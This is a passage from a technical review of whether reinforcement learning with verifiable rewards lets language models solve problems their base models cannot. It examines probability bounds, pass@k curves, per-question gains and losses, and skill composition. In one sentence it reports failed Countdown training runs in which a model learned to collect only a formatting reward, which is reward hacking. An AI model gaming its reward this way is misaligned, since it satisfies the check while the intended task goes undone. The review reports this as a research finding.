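Pinsker's inequality is wasteful here, and a sharper calculation gives a real limit. Treat y′ as one outcome and everything else as the other. If the model raises y′ from τ to p, the KL divergence is at least

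p ln(p/τ) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − τ))

For τ = 10⁻⁴ and a budget of half a nat, p can be at most about 8.6%, which is 860 times the starting probability. A model can reach this limit by raising the probability of y′ and scaling down the probabilities of all other responses by the same factor. Because the limit is attainable, a budget of half a nat can't guarantee that rare responses stay rare.

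### A bound multiplied along the sequence

In Theorem C.3 of version 4, Wu and colleagues split each update into a part that promotes sampled correct responses and a part that demotes sampled wrong ones, without using a KL budget. They argue that a response with a base probability below ε will not appear among the correct samples, so only the demotions can change its probability.

Lowering the probability of a wrong token leaves more for the alternatives. The proof shows that one such step multiplies the probability of any other token at that position by at most e^(2η), where η is the learning rate. Over K updates, the probability of a response of T tokens can therefore grow by a factor of at most exp(2ηTK). Even with η = 0.000001, T = 5,000 and K = 1,000, this factor is about 22,000. For a response just below a cutoff of 10⁻⁴, the upper bound is then about 2.2, which places no limit on its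 probability because it exceeds 1.

Letting ε go to zero doesn't fix the theorem, because the theorem needs the trained model's probability to stay below ε, and the bound of 22,000ε is too large by the same factor however small ε is. Even a factor of 1.1 would be too much, since a response at 0.95ε under the base model could end up above ε. The argument supports a weaker statement with two cutoffs, in which a response below ε for the base model stays below 22,000ε for the trained one. If ε is above about 1 in 22,000, that bound exceeds 1 and excludes nothing.

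The calculation is only illustrative, because η in the proof is a step size applied directly to the token scores. A training program applies its learning rate to the network's weights, and how far the scores move depends on the network.

The proof would still fail with a smaller factor, because it relies on the claim that promoting sampled correct responses cannot affect an unsampled one. Responses share their beginnings, and a network uses the same weights for all of them, so promoting one can affect another.

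### Responses that begin the same way

Suppose a correct response starts with token a, which has probability 0.01, and continues with token b, which has probability 0.001 after a. The rest follows with certainty, so the whole response has probability 0.00001. In 1,000 samples, about ten responses start with a, and the chance that at least one of them continues with b is about 1%.

Suppose that most of those ten are correct. Training raises the probability of a to 0.5. It also favours the tokens that followed a in the sampled responses, so the probability of b after a falls by half to 0.0005. The unsampled response now has a probability of 0.5 × 0.0005 = 0.00025, which is 25 times what it was and above a cutoff of 10⁻⁴, even though it was never sampled. It has about a 22% chance of appearing in the next 1,000 samples, and if it does, training can reward it directly.

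The same thing would happen if the model were a lookup table instead of a neural network, with a separate row of probabilities for every partial response, because all responses that start with a use the same entry for their first token. The average policy-gradient update to this table raises the score of a exactly when responses that start with a are correct more often than the model's responses in general. The response with b makes up a thousandth of the responses that start with a, so whether it is correct hardly affects the update.

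Theorem C.3 does not account for this because its token-level bound includes only demotions at each position. In the example, promotion alone multiplied the first token's probability by 50.

### Responses that share weights

Shared weights can connect responses that have no tokens in common. Consider a model with a single adjustable number t and two responses of interest, y and z:

- P(z) = t/2
- P(y) = max(0, t − 0.5)/2

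Other responses take the remaining probability. At t = 0.4, z has a probability of 0.2 and y has a probability of exactly zero, so the model can never write y. Training that rewards only z raises t. When t reaches 0.8, z has a probability of 0.4 and y has a probability of 0.15.

This toy model is not a softmax model, which could never give y a probability of exactly zero. It shows only that a response's probability can change even if the response is never sampled. The exact-support theorem also relies on the inference from "never sampled" to "unchanged".

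For real networks there is a formula for the change. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, state it for training in very small steps along the exact gradient:

rate of change of log π(y|x) = average over training prompts x′ of Cov[r(x′, y′), K(y, y′)]

Here y′ is a response drawn from the model on prompt x′, r is its reward, and Cov is the covariance over those draws. K, the tangent kernel, is the inner product of the gradients of the log-probabilities of y and y′. It is positive when a small change to the weights that makes y′ more likely also makes y more likely. So y becomes more likely when the responses whose probabilities rise with its own have above-average rewards. The reward of y itself is weighted by its probability, which is practically zero for a response of thousands of tokens, so nearly all of the change comes from other responses.

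Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, measured one part of the kernel, which describes how strongly training on one text affects another. A language model computes a vector of features for the text so far, and its last layer turns the vector into token scores. Raising a token's score in one context also raises it in another, in proportion to the inner product of the two feature vectors. The average cosine similarity between features from different samples was 0.606 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.656 for Qwen2.5-3B. If the vectors have similar lengths, this part alone raises a promoted token's score in an unrelated context by more than half as much as in the context where training promoted it. Much of this increase cancels in practice, because the same token also occurs in wrong responses, and training on those lowers its score.

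Li and colleagues tested the effect in a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, small enough for them to compute every probability exactly. The model answered each of 64 multiplication prompts with one of 100 two-digit strings. For each prompt, the checker accepted the right answer and one designated wrong string, and the researchers varied how many prompts had the same wrong string.

When each wrong string was acceptable on a single prompt, its share of the accepted probability fell from the base model's 12.8% to 2.5%, because the other 63 prompts pushed that string down. If training only filtered each prompt's own responses, the share would have stayed at 12.8%. When all 64 prompts accepted the same string, its share averaged 16.0%, but the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%, so this average isn't good evidence of a rise above the base model. There is much stronger evidence that the share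 increased with the number of prompts that accepted the string. It did so at 10 of the 11 optimiser and learning-rate settings, and the trend nearly disappeared when each prompt had its own parameters. The main runs used exact averages over all responses instead of samples, so they show transfer between prompts but, strictly, don't show what happens to unsampled responses.

Training on other prompts can raise a model's success rate on a hard prompt that it never solves during training. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, treats a model as a mixture of solution strategies that all prompts share, and shows that an idealised update multiplies each strategy's weight by exp(τf), where f is the strategy's average success over all prompts and τ now stands for training time. Suppose a strategy has a weight of 0.1% and is the only one that solves a hard prompt. If it succeeds on 90% of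 prompts overall and the others succeed on 50%, then by τ = 10 its weight and the success rate on the hard prompt are both about 5%. Successes on easier prompts could account for nearly all of the rise.

Liu's title refers to the opposite case. If each strategy is the only one that solves certain prompts, any gain in average accuracy must lower success on some prompts, because raising one strategy's weight lowers another's. Liu concludes that reinforcement learning cannot widen the reasoning frontier. But Liu's model fixes in advance how well each strategy does on each prompt, so it cannot represent a new or improved strategy.

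Other work reports losses of this kind in language models. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) found that learning to solve some training problems made correct solutions to others less likely, and that training tended to favour problems whose solutions were already likely under the base model. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) likewise describes prompts as fragile under finite-sample training when a model can solve them only through repeated sampling.

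### Why demoting a wrong token can hurt rare alternatives

When training lowers the probability of a wrong token, the probability it loses must go to other tokens. Often nearly all of it goes to the token that was already the most likely, which leaves little for rare correct answers. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) analyses this "squeezing effect" in training on preferences, where it can lower the probability of both preferred and rejected responses.

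Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Sampled Token*, derive the effect for RLVR from the softmax. Let p_w be the probability of a wrong token w that the model sampled, and z_v the score of token v. Then

∂p_w/∂z_w = p_w(1 − p_w), and ∂p_w/∂z_v = −p_w p_v for every other token v

A negative update lowers p_w by reducing the score of w in proportion to p_w(1 − p_w) and raising the score of every other token v in proportion to p_w p_v. The most likely alternative therefore gets the largest rise, and a rare one gets almost none. After the softmax, a token gains probability only if its score rose by more than the probability-weighted average.

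Suppose the favourite has a probability of 0.90, the wrong token 0.09 and a rare correct token 0.01. The formulas give score changes in the ratio +0.90 to −0.91 to +0.01. A large update with exactly those changes takes the favourite to 0.980, the wrong token to 0.016 and the correct token to 0.0045. The correct token loses more than half of its probability, even though the update lowers only the wrong token's score.

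The outcome is different if the favourite is the wrong token. Swapping the first two tokens and taking a step of the same size raises the rare correct token from 1.00% to 1.09%. For small steps, the softmax formulas imply that a very rare alternative gains only if the demoted token's probability is greater than the sum of the squared probabilities of all the tokens, which is 0.82 in this example. The favourite's probability is never below that sum, but a lower-ranked token's probability usually is.

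When training demotes a token, the scores of the alternatives rise in proportion to their probabilities, so the most likely alternative can gain probability while rare tokens lose it. Wu and colleagues instead state in their proof that the freed probability itself spreads in proportion to the current policy, which would raise every alternative by the same factor. Their upper bound still holds for a demotion, but the actual change may be a decrease.

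A model samples its most likely token most often, so training often lowers that token's probability as well as raising it. If all tokens led to wrong answers equally often, the two effects would cancel on average. Squeezing prevails when the most likely token leads to right answers more often than the alternatives do, and concentrating probability on it then also improves accuracy.

Peng and colleagues tracked the probabilities of the top-ranked tokens during training. With GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average log-probability of the top token rose almost to zero, while those of the second and third fell below −8 and −10 respectively (probabilities of about 0.03% and 0.005%). Training only on correct responses concentrated probability on the top token even more, and training only on wrong responses slowed the concentration but didn't stop it.

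They also propose a remedy, CaSP, which acts at positions where the model is uncertain. When a response is correct, CaSP spreads a small part of the increase in probability over the model's three most probable tokens, regardless of which token it sampled. When a response is wrong, CaSP lowers the sampled token's probability more strongly if that token was the most probable one. The table gives average scores over six mathematics benchmarks.

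| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@1 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@256 | Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, pass@1 | Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 25.8% | 76.4% | 14.2% | 68.9% |
| GRPO | 41.7% | 76.1% | 23.3% | 69.5% |
| Correct responses only | 39.5% | 72.5% | 20.6% | 67.8% |
| Wrong responses only | 39.5% | 80.3% | 22.5% | 69.7% |
| CaSP | 43.4% | 80.5% | 24.0% | 70.8% |

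The fourth row is hard to reconcile with the sampling argument. Training on wrong responses alone never directly promotes a correct response, yet it raised the Qwen model's pass@1 by 13.7 points and its pass@256 by 3.9. Squeezing does occur at the token level, but in this run it did not reduce the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts, whereas promoting correct responses alone did reduce that share.

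The result doesn't carry over to every task. On the logic benchmark SynLogic, a method that relies mainly on demotions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 from 3.1% to 0.8%, while GRPO raised it to 34.0%. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that CaSP cannot directly recover a useful token that ranks below the top few.

### What would make the claim a theorem

Suppose training never samples a response whose probability is below the cutoff ε, and an update can never raise the probability of a response that training did not sample. Then a response that starts below ε can never become more likely, so the sequence-level claim follows.

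If updates acted on each response separately, the theorem would hold for exact support but could fail for support defined by a positive probability cutoff. If one wrong response holds 99% of the probability and training eliminates it, rescaling makes every other response 100 times more likely, which can lift unsampled responses above the cutoff. The theorem would need an update rule that moves the freed probability only to sampled responses.

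No standard RLVR setup meets these conditions. Language models write token by token, so different responses can share their opening tokens, and they use the same weights for every prompt. Even the per-prompt control in Li and colleagues' experiment does not meet the conditions, because it writes answers one digit at a time, so 40 and 42 share their first step. The condition on sampling also fails, since almost every long response that training samples had a probability below any usable cutoff.

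The losses at large k that proponents of the reweighting view cite are evidence that updates on one prompt affect others. Liu proves that if each prompt had its own independent table and training followed the exact gradient, the success rate on every prompt would rise or stay the same, so the trained model's pass@k could never fall below the base model's. In published comparisons it does fall below, so updates on some prompts are probably lowering success on others, though Liu notes that sampling noise can also cause temporary drops. The same effect across prompts could raise success on questions the model never solved during training, and experiments can test this by holding out a pattern of steps from training.

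## Whether trained models solve problems the base model does not reach by repeated sampling

Another way to test the support claim is to give the base model and its trained version hundreds or thousands of attempts at the same problems. If training only makes a model more reliable, the base model should solve every problem the trained model solves, given enough attempts. These tests measure whether a model solves a problem at least once, so they can't show which individual responses training made possible.

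### Pass@k curves that cross

Yue and colleagues compared public RLVR models with their base models in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. Most of the mathematics models came from SimpleRL-Zoo, which trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models on school and competition problems and rewarded only correct final answers. Each base model and its trained version got the same prompt, without worked examples, because examples might have improved the base model's reasoning. Omitting examples puts the base model at a disadvantage when it has few attempts, since it often writes badly formatted or nonsensical responses without them.

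With one attempt per problem, the trained models scored higher than their base models. As the number of attempts grew, the base models caught up, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts, and then overtook them. With 128 attempts per problem on the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version. A model trained with another recipe started nearly 30% ahead of its base model and still lost its lead. The pattern was the same in coding and visual reasoning.

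Yue and colleagues conclude that every reasoning path of the trained model was already present in the base model. The curves can't establish this, because they give only the number of questions each model solves. If the base model leads by 9 points, it could solve every question the trained model solves, plus another 9% of all questions. It could also solve 15% of all questions that the trained model misses, and miss 6% that the trained model solves. Only the first case fits the conclusion, and telling the two apart requires comparing the models question by question.

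### Gains and losses by question

The October 2026 version of Wu and colleagues' paper does this matching. A question counts as gained if only the trained model solved it at least once, and as lost if only the base model did. The first four models in the table each had 8,192 attempts per mathematics question and 2,048 per question on the other benchmarks, which cover science, coding, logic, language and factual recall. The 14-billion-parameter models had half as many, and OLMo had 256. Kangheng-OVR answered only visual mathematics questions, with 8,192 attempts at each.

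The last column gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if each changed question were equally likely to be a gain or a loss. It does not come from the paper.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 | Below 1 in a million |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 | Below 1 in a million |
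| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 | 0.3% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 | Below 1 in a million |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 | 1% |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 | 34% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 | 14% |
| Kangheng-OVR-7B | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 | 100% |

Losses exceed gains in every row, as Wu and colleagues emphasise, but in the last three rows the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The imbalance is much larger for the two ProRL models, which are also the smallest of the DeepSeek-derived models. The losses are also small compared with the number of questions the models still solve. ProRL-1.5B-v2, for example, solved 93% of the questions that its base model solved.

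Matching the questions each model solved also finds changes that don't show up in a benchmark score. On one language task, AceReason-Nemotron-7B and its base model each solved 12 of 50 questions, but only 10 of those questions were the same.

### How much of this could be chance

A question can be counted as gained or lost even if training did not change the model's success rate on it. Suppose the base and trained models each get n attempts at a question, with a 1/n chance of solving it on each attempt. Each model then has about a 63% chance of at least one success, so there is about a 47% chance that exactly one of them succeeds. Any question with a success rate near 1/n can therefore easily change category if the experiment is repeated.

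This kind of noise produces gains and losses equally often. It can't explain why ProRL-1.5B-v2 lost 127 more questions than it gained, but it could explain many of the 48 gains. One could find out how many by comparing the base model's samples with a second batch from the same model.

On AIME 2024, with 8,192 attempts per problem, the base model solved 93.3% of the problems and ProRL-1.5B-v1 solved 83.3%. This is weak evidence that training reduced the range of problems the model can solve, because the benchmark has only 30 problems and the gap comes from three that the base model solved and the trained model did not. If gains and losses were equally likely, three changes would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

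By the 95% bound given earlier, a question with no success in 8,192 attempts could still have a success rate of almost 0.04%. Of the 48 questions that ProRL-1.5B-v2 gained, 39 were outside mathematics, where the base model had at most 2,048 attempts. The bound for those is about 0.15%, or one success in 680 attempts, and a question with that success rate is still within the base model's reach.

### Lucky answers

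Guessing also succeeds more often as the number of attempts grows. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve a given problem 12% of the time with 128 attempts, 64% with 1,024 and 99.97% with 8,192. The last figure is higher than the 93.3% that Wu and colleagues report for the base model. Language models don't guess evenly over all thousand numbers, but a score from that many attempts can't by itself be evidence of reasoning.

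Guessing also helps whichever model gives more varied wrong answers. If training makes a model repeat the same wrong answer, it will guess the correct answer less often and will be scored as solving fewer problems. This could explain some of the losses on mathematics.

To check for lucky answers, Yue and colleagues took the GSM8K school problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts and read the reasoning in every response with the correct answer. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had at least one for 5 of 6 problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. So the base model seems to have really solved most of these problems, although the researchers checked only a few and required just one valid response for each.

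Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that RLVR often shows larger gains when scoring requires a valid chain of reasoning as well as a correct answer. They also warn that a written chain need not reflect how the model reached its answer.

Coding benchmarks mostly avoid this problem, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck. On the three coding benchmarks in Wu and colleagues' comparison, ProRL-1.5B-v1 gained 16 questions and lost 37, so lucky answers can't account for all the losses.

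### What the sampler removes

Both studies sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. These settings remove much of the low-probability tail that a test of rare successes is supposed to measure. If a token has a probability of 1% and the only alternative has 99%, the temperature reduces the first to about 0.05%, and top-p then discards it.

The cut can also exaggerate the effect of training. Suppose that, after the temperature adjustment, the base model gives 94% of the probability at some position to a few leading tokens and 4% to a rare token that the only correct solution needs. The leading tokens total less than the 95% cutoff, so the sampler keeps the rare one too. If training moves these figures to 96% and 3%, the leading tokens reach the cutoff and the sampler drops the rare one. The trained model never solves the question, however many attempts it gets, even though the rare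 token lost only a quarter of its probability.

Sampling both models at a temperature of 1 with no truncation would be a fairer test of which problems each can reach. It would probably lower both models' single-attempt scores, but it would measure the distributions that the theory describes.

### ProRL and its puzzles

The main opposing claim comes from Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues (2025), who state in the title of their ProRL paper that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries". According to Tu and colleagues, the paper reports solutions that sampling the base model alone does not reach, with the largest gains where the base model was initially weakest. Liu and three co-authors also contributed to Wu and colleagues' more sceptical paper.

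ProRL's training data included Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles whose answers a program can check. Wu and colleagues tested the model on puzzles that the ProRL paper had singled out as hard for the base model. They left these puzzles out of their counts of gained and lost questions, so the 175 losses and 48 gains don't cover the tasks where the ProRL paper made its strongest claims.

The results differ by puzzle:

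| Puzzle | Base, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Largest budget | Base at that budget | ProRL at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Hard graph colouring | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0% | 88.1% | 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% |
| arc_1d (number patterns) | 1% | 4% | 2,048 | 57% | 68% |
| boxnet (structured plans) | 2.4% | 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
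| Leg counting | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |
| Power functions | 46.5% | 62.4% | 1,024 | 100% | 90.1% |

The first two rows are what we would expect if training made rare successes common. The same explanation probably applies to the 20-vertex puzzle, since the base model was still improving quickly at the largest number of attempts. The boxnet result is the best evidence that a trained model can solve problems the base model does not reach by repeated sampling, because ProRL kept its lead through 16,384 attempts. But ProRL solved only half of the boxnet questions, and the base model was still improving slowly.

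Some of these curves are hard to explain by repeated sampling alone. The questions that remain after many failures are the harder ones, so an equally large new batch of attempts should solve a smaller share of them. On the dice puzzle, the base model had solved 32% of questions after 128 attempts. By 2,048 attempts it had solved about a third of the rest, bringing the total to 54%. The next 2,048 attempts solved 70% of the questions still left. On the 20-vertex puzzle, the base model improved from 37% to 41% between 512 and 1,024 attempts, then jumped to 76% at 2,048. These jumps could be accidents of a small set of questions, or something besides the number of attempts may have changed between budgets, such as the prompt or the way the program read answers.

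The losses on the last two puzzles are harder to attribute to chance. On power functions, the base model solved every question within 32 attempts, while ProRL reached 90.1% after eight attempts and stayed there through 1,024. ProRL must have become far less likely to give an accepted answer to the remaining questions, since it failed them about a thousand times in a row. Its reasoning may not have got worse, though, because the curve would be just as flat if ProRL consistently rounded or formatted those answers in a way the checker rejects.

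### Supervised fine-tuning from the same starting point

To test whether some loss is unavoidable in any further training, Wu and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same mathematics dataset, one with DAPO, the RLVR algorithm described earlier, and the other with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate written solutions. They then gave each model 256 attempts per question.

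| Benchmark | SFT: gained, lost | DAPO: gained, lost | Base pass@256 | SFT pass@256 | DAPO pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 5, 1 | 2, 0 | 50.0% | 63.3% | 56.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 | 100% | 100% | 92.5% |
| MATH500 | 15, 2 | 6, 12 | 96.4% | 99.0% | 95.2% |
| Minerva | 28, 18 | 12, 34 | 63.2% | 66.9% | 55.2% |
| OlympiadBench | 49, 25 | 25, 61 | 78.2% | 81.8% | 72.9% |

Across these five benchmarks, SFT gained 97 questions and lost 46, while DAPO gained 45 and lost 110. On the sixth, AIME 2024, SFT left the total unchanged and DAPO raised it by one. With a single attempt, however, DAPO often did better than SFT. For example, it solved 85.0% of MATH500, compared with 78.2% for SFT.

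So a model of this size can learn from this dataset without a net loss in the number of questions it can solve by repeated sampling. SFT uses complete solutions, whereas DAPO uses only a verdict on the model's own solutions, so the comparison doesn't show that imitation makes better use of the same information. The result is consistent with Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation from a stronger model can let the student solve problems it couldn't solve before. The SFT model also failed on dozens of questions that the base model had solved, so forgetting is not unique to reinforcement learning.

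In another experiment, Wu and colleagues followed the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model through DAPO training and found that it lost more questions as training continued. On OlympiadBench, the model had gained 13 questions and lost 22 after 30 steps. After 300 steps it had gained only 5 and lost 61, and its pass@256 had fallen from 88.0% to 79.7%. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, some intermediate checkpoints solved more questions than the starting model, but the final ones solved fewer, so a single comparison at the end of training can miss gains that the model made and then lost. Yue and colleagues also found that pass@256 fell as training went on.

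ProRL's periodic resets were meant to keep a long run exploring, but it still lost more questions than it gained. This counts against the idea that RLVR needs only more steps to expand a model's reach. But *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims in its full title that reinforcement learning with a curriculum, meaning a planned order of training problems, can take a model beyond its base. Yue and colleagues' largest model has 32 billion parameters and the largest in Wu and colleagues' counts has 14 billion, so we can't tell from either study what happens in much larger models.

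### More varied tokens, less varied answers

Trained models may lose questions because training makes their output less varied. The entropy of final answers fell for every trained model, which fits this explanation. But Wu and colleagues also measured token entropy on the same mathematics benchmarks, and it did not always fall.

| Trained model | Token entropy, before → after | Answer entropy, before → after |
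|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
| AceReason-7B | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 |
| AceReason-14B | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 |
| DAPO-32B | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |

Average next-token entropy rose in ProRL and DAPO-32B after training, but their answers agreed more often. This is possible because many different wordings and lines of reasoning can end in the same answer. Developers who use token entropy during training to check that a model is still exploring could therefore miss a narrowing of its answers.

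Lower answer entropy doesn't prove that a model has lost the ability to produce any answer. Suppose a model is right half the time and spreads its other answers evenly over 16 wrong ones, which gives an entropy of 2.08 nats. If training raises its accuracy to 80% and makes all the wrong answers rarer by the same factor, entropy falls to 1.05 nats, although every answer is still possible. A model that only gets more accurate would often show the same drop as one that stops trying alternatives. Telling the two apart would require measuring how varied the correct solutions are.

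### Why reweighting can't explain the losses

As shown earlier, the exponential tilt can bring a question within a model's reach but can never put one out of reach.

The reweighting view predicts the gains but rules out the losses. People usually read the evidence the other way, and proponents of the view cite the lost questions to show that training is confined to what the base model could do.

One possible cause is that all prompts share the model's parameters, so updates on training prompts can lower success on benchmark questions. Another is finite sampling during training. When the samples include a common correct method but not a rare one, the update can lower the rare method's probability. The evaluation sampler could cause further losses, as in the top-p example above.

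To separate these causes, one could run the same comparison on the training questions and on similar questions held out from training, with truncation switched off. Losses only on the held-out questions would point to interference between prompts.

Wu and colleagues have one measurement that doesn't depend on sampling from either the base model or ProRL. They computed the perplexity, under each of the two, of solutions written by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. For questions that ProRL had lost, these solutions were less likely under ProRL in every comparison. On AIME 2024, the perplexity of Sonnet 4's solutions rose from 1.70 under the base model to 2.12 under ProRL. For the OlympiadBench questions that ProRL had gained, it fell from 1.65 to 1.38.

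This suggests that at least some losses reflect a change in the model and not just in the sampler. But ProRL also assigned lower probability to other models' solutions on questions that neither it nor the base model solved, where the perplexity of Sonnet 4's AIME 2024 solutions rose from 8.76 to 14.91. ProRL may simply have moved away from those models' writing style. The gained questions are the exception, but ProRL-1.5B-v1 gained only three on OlympiadBench.

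### Where the gains might come from

Wu and colleagues suggest two sources for the gains on puzzles such as arc_1d, boxnet and 20-vertex graph colouring. They offered these as explanations in the fourth version of their paper and call them hypotheses in the October 2026 version.

The less interesting explanation for the gains is format. The base model often wrote answers that the checker couldn't read, such as fractions in the wrong notation or plans with extra layers of structure. Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and converted many of these answers before scoring them, so the remaining gains are not due to the mismatches they corrected. Other mismatches could remain, especially on boxnet, where an answer must be a list of key-value pairs in a set form.

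The other possibility is that training makes a model better at completing several steps in one response when it could already do each step some of the time. The chess player in the earlier example improved this way, by choosing reliably among familiar moves. In graph colouring, a move would be choosing a colour for a vertex.

We can't tell from the pass@k results whether this happened, because nobody controlled which steps the base model had already learned or which combinations it had seen.

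## Whether combining known steps goes beyond the base model

Suppose a problem takes twenty steps, and the base model gets each step right half the time, whatever came before. It solves the problem with probability 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. Training on such problems would achieve very little, because the model would hardly ever write a correct response and be rewarded for it.

Problems made of two such steps are much easier to learn from. The model solves them one time in four, so about 90% of groups of eight responses contain both correct and wrong ones. Suppose training on two-step problems raises the success rate of each step from 0.5 to 0.95 in every context. The model would then solve the twenty-step problem about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). That is about 376,000 times the base model's rate, although no training problem had more than two steps.

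If each step is a single token, the token-level claim holds in this example, because the base model already gave every correct token a probability of one half. The sequence-level claim fails at a cutoff of one in a million. The problem was also outside the base model's practical reach, since 1,000 attempts would have had a 0.1% chance of solving it. The exponential tilt does not cover this change, because it describes each training prompt separately and the training prompts included no twenty-step problems.

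The calculation assumes that training improves each step in every context. If training improved only the first two steps of a problem, the twenty-step success rate would be 3.4 in a million. Several experiments test how far such gains carry over, using tasks whose steps the researchers know.

### From two steps to more

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues built a task from 25 functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing adjacent repeats. The functions have meaningless names such as func_16, so a model can't guess from the names what they do.

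Training had two stages. In the first, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved problems that used one function, with the function's definition in the prompt. The researchers kept the correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the result, so that it had to memorize what each function did. In the second, they used reinforcement learning on problems that nest two functions, such as func_2(func_16(x)), and rewarded only a correct final string. The test problems combined functions from a different set.

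Accuracy rose from 5% to around 30% on three-function problems and from 1% to 15% on four-function problems, so the gain carried over to new functions and longer chains. It carried over only partly, because these scores were lower than the chain calculation in the last column, which assumes that the model applies each function correctly 80% of the time, matching its score on two functions.

| Functions in the problem | Accuracy after training on two-function problems | Accuracy if every step succeeded 80% of the time |
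|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 64% |
| 3 | 27% | 51% |
| 4 | 15% | 41% |

Part of the shortfall may come from string length. Some functions duplicate every character or put brackets around it, so later functions often process longer strings than earlier ones.

A problem can also be easier than its number of functions suggests. For example, one function reverses the order of words, which leaves a single-word input unchanged. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) reuses the task but drops functions that duplicate others or leave most inputs unchanged.

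In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found a similar partial carry-over in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. They trained Qwen2.5 models on puzzles with three or four numbers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's pass@32 rose from 2% to 68% on puzzles with five numbers and from 1% to 41% on puzzles with six.

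Park and colleagues also found that the same number of operations can be easier or harder depending on how they fit together. Among the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers to four-number puzzles that ended in a division, 88% were right when they divided one pair of numbers by another, 77% when they divided a three-number expression by a single number, and 61% when they divided a single number by a three-number expression.

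To write A/(B − C/D), the model must choose the first division before writing the expression that follows. When Park and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter model write every operation before both of its operands, the difference between the two lopsided forms mostly disappeared. So a step's success rate depends on where it appears.

Training on short problems doesn't always work, either. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained only on three-number puzzles, all three runs failed, whereas all three succeeded with four-number puzzles. Correct formatting alone earned a small reward, and in the failed runs the model learned to collect only that. Park and colleagues concluded that this model needed harder and more varied puzzles to learn more than formatting.

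### Why practising single steps is often not enough

Chaining steps seems to require more than performing each one reliably. Yuan and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on single functions only, and accuracy on those peaked at around 90%. If combining functions added no difficulty, accuracy on pairs would have been about 81%. Instead it stayed below 25%, and accuracy on three or more functions was consistently near zero.

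*OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar result in mathematics. Models that learned two skills separately, often reaching more than 69% on each, did not reliably solve problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues suggest this happened because the training gave the models no incentive to combine the skills.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of practice from the same starting point. It used 24 of the string functions and added ten "routing mechanisms", which determine which earlier results a step receives. After supervised fine-tuning on three-step solutions, two copies of the model each had 300 training steps of reinforcement learning, one on single operations and the other on three-step problems. On four-step combinations that were in neither copy's training, accuracy was 4.8% before reinforcement learning, 14.8% after practice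 on single operations and 42.6% after practice on three-step problems.

Some of this advantage could come from extra practice, since every three-step response uses three functions. Another of their experiments is harder to explain that way. They removed eight functions from the reinforcement-learning data, then put them back either alone or within combinations. Putting them back within combinations restored much of the lost performance, but putting them back alone did little for longer problems, even though the model was still practising combinations of the other functions. The ability to combine functions therefore seems partly general and partly tied to the functions the model has practised combining.

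*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, by He, Li and colleagues (2026), breaks the difficulty into three parts. It uses data structures, such as arrays and search trees, that a model must update by hand. One group of models trained on single operations and another on sequences of operations, for the same number of training steps. Problem lengths were 5 to 10 in training and up to 30 in testing. The tests added one difficulty at a time:

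- *A longer horizon.* The model repeats one operation, such as inserting an item, and an early mistake spoils everything after it. Training on single insertions improved long sequences only marginally.
- *Switching between skills.* The model alternates between insertions and deletions. Training on single operations gave little or no improvement over the base model on these sequences.
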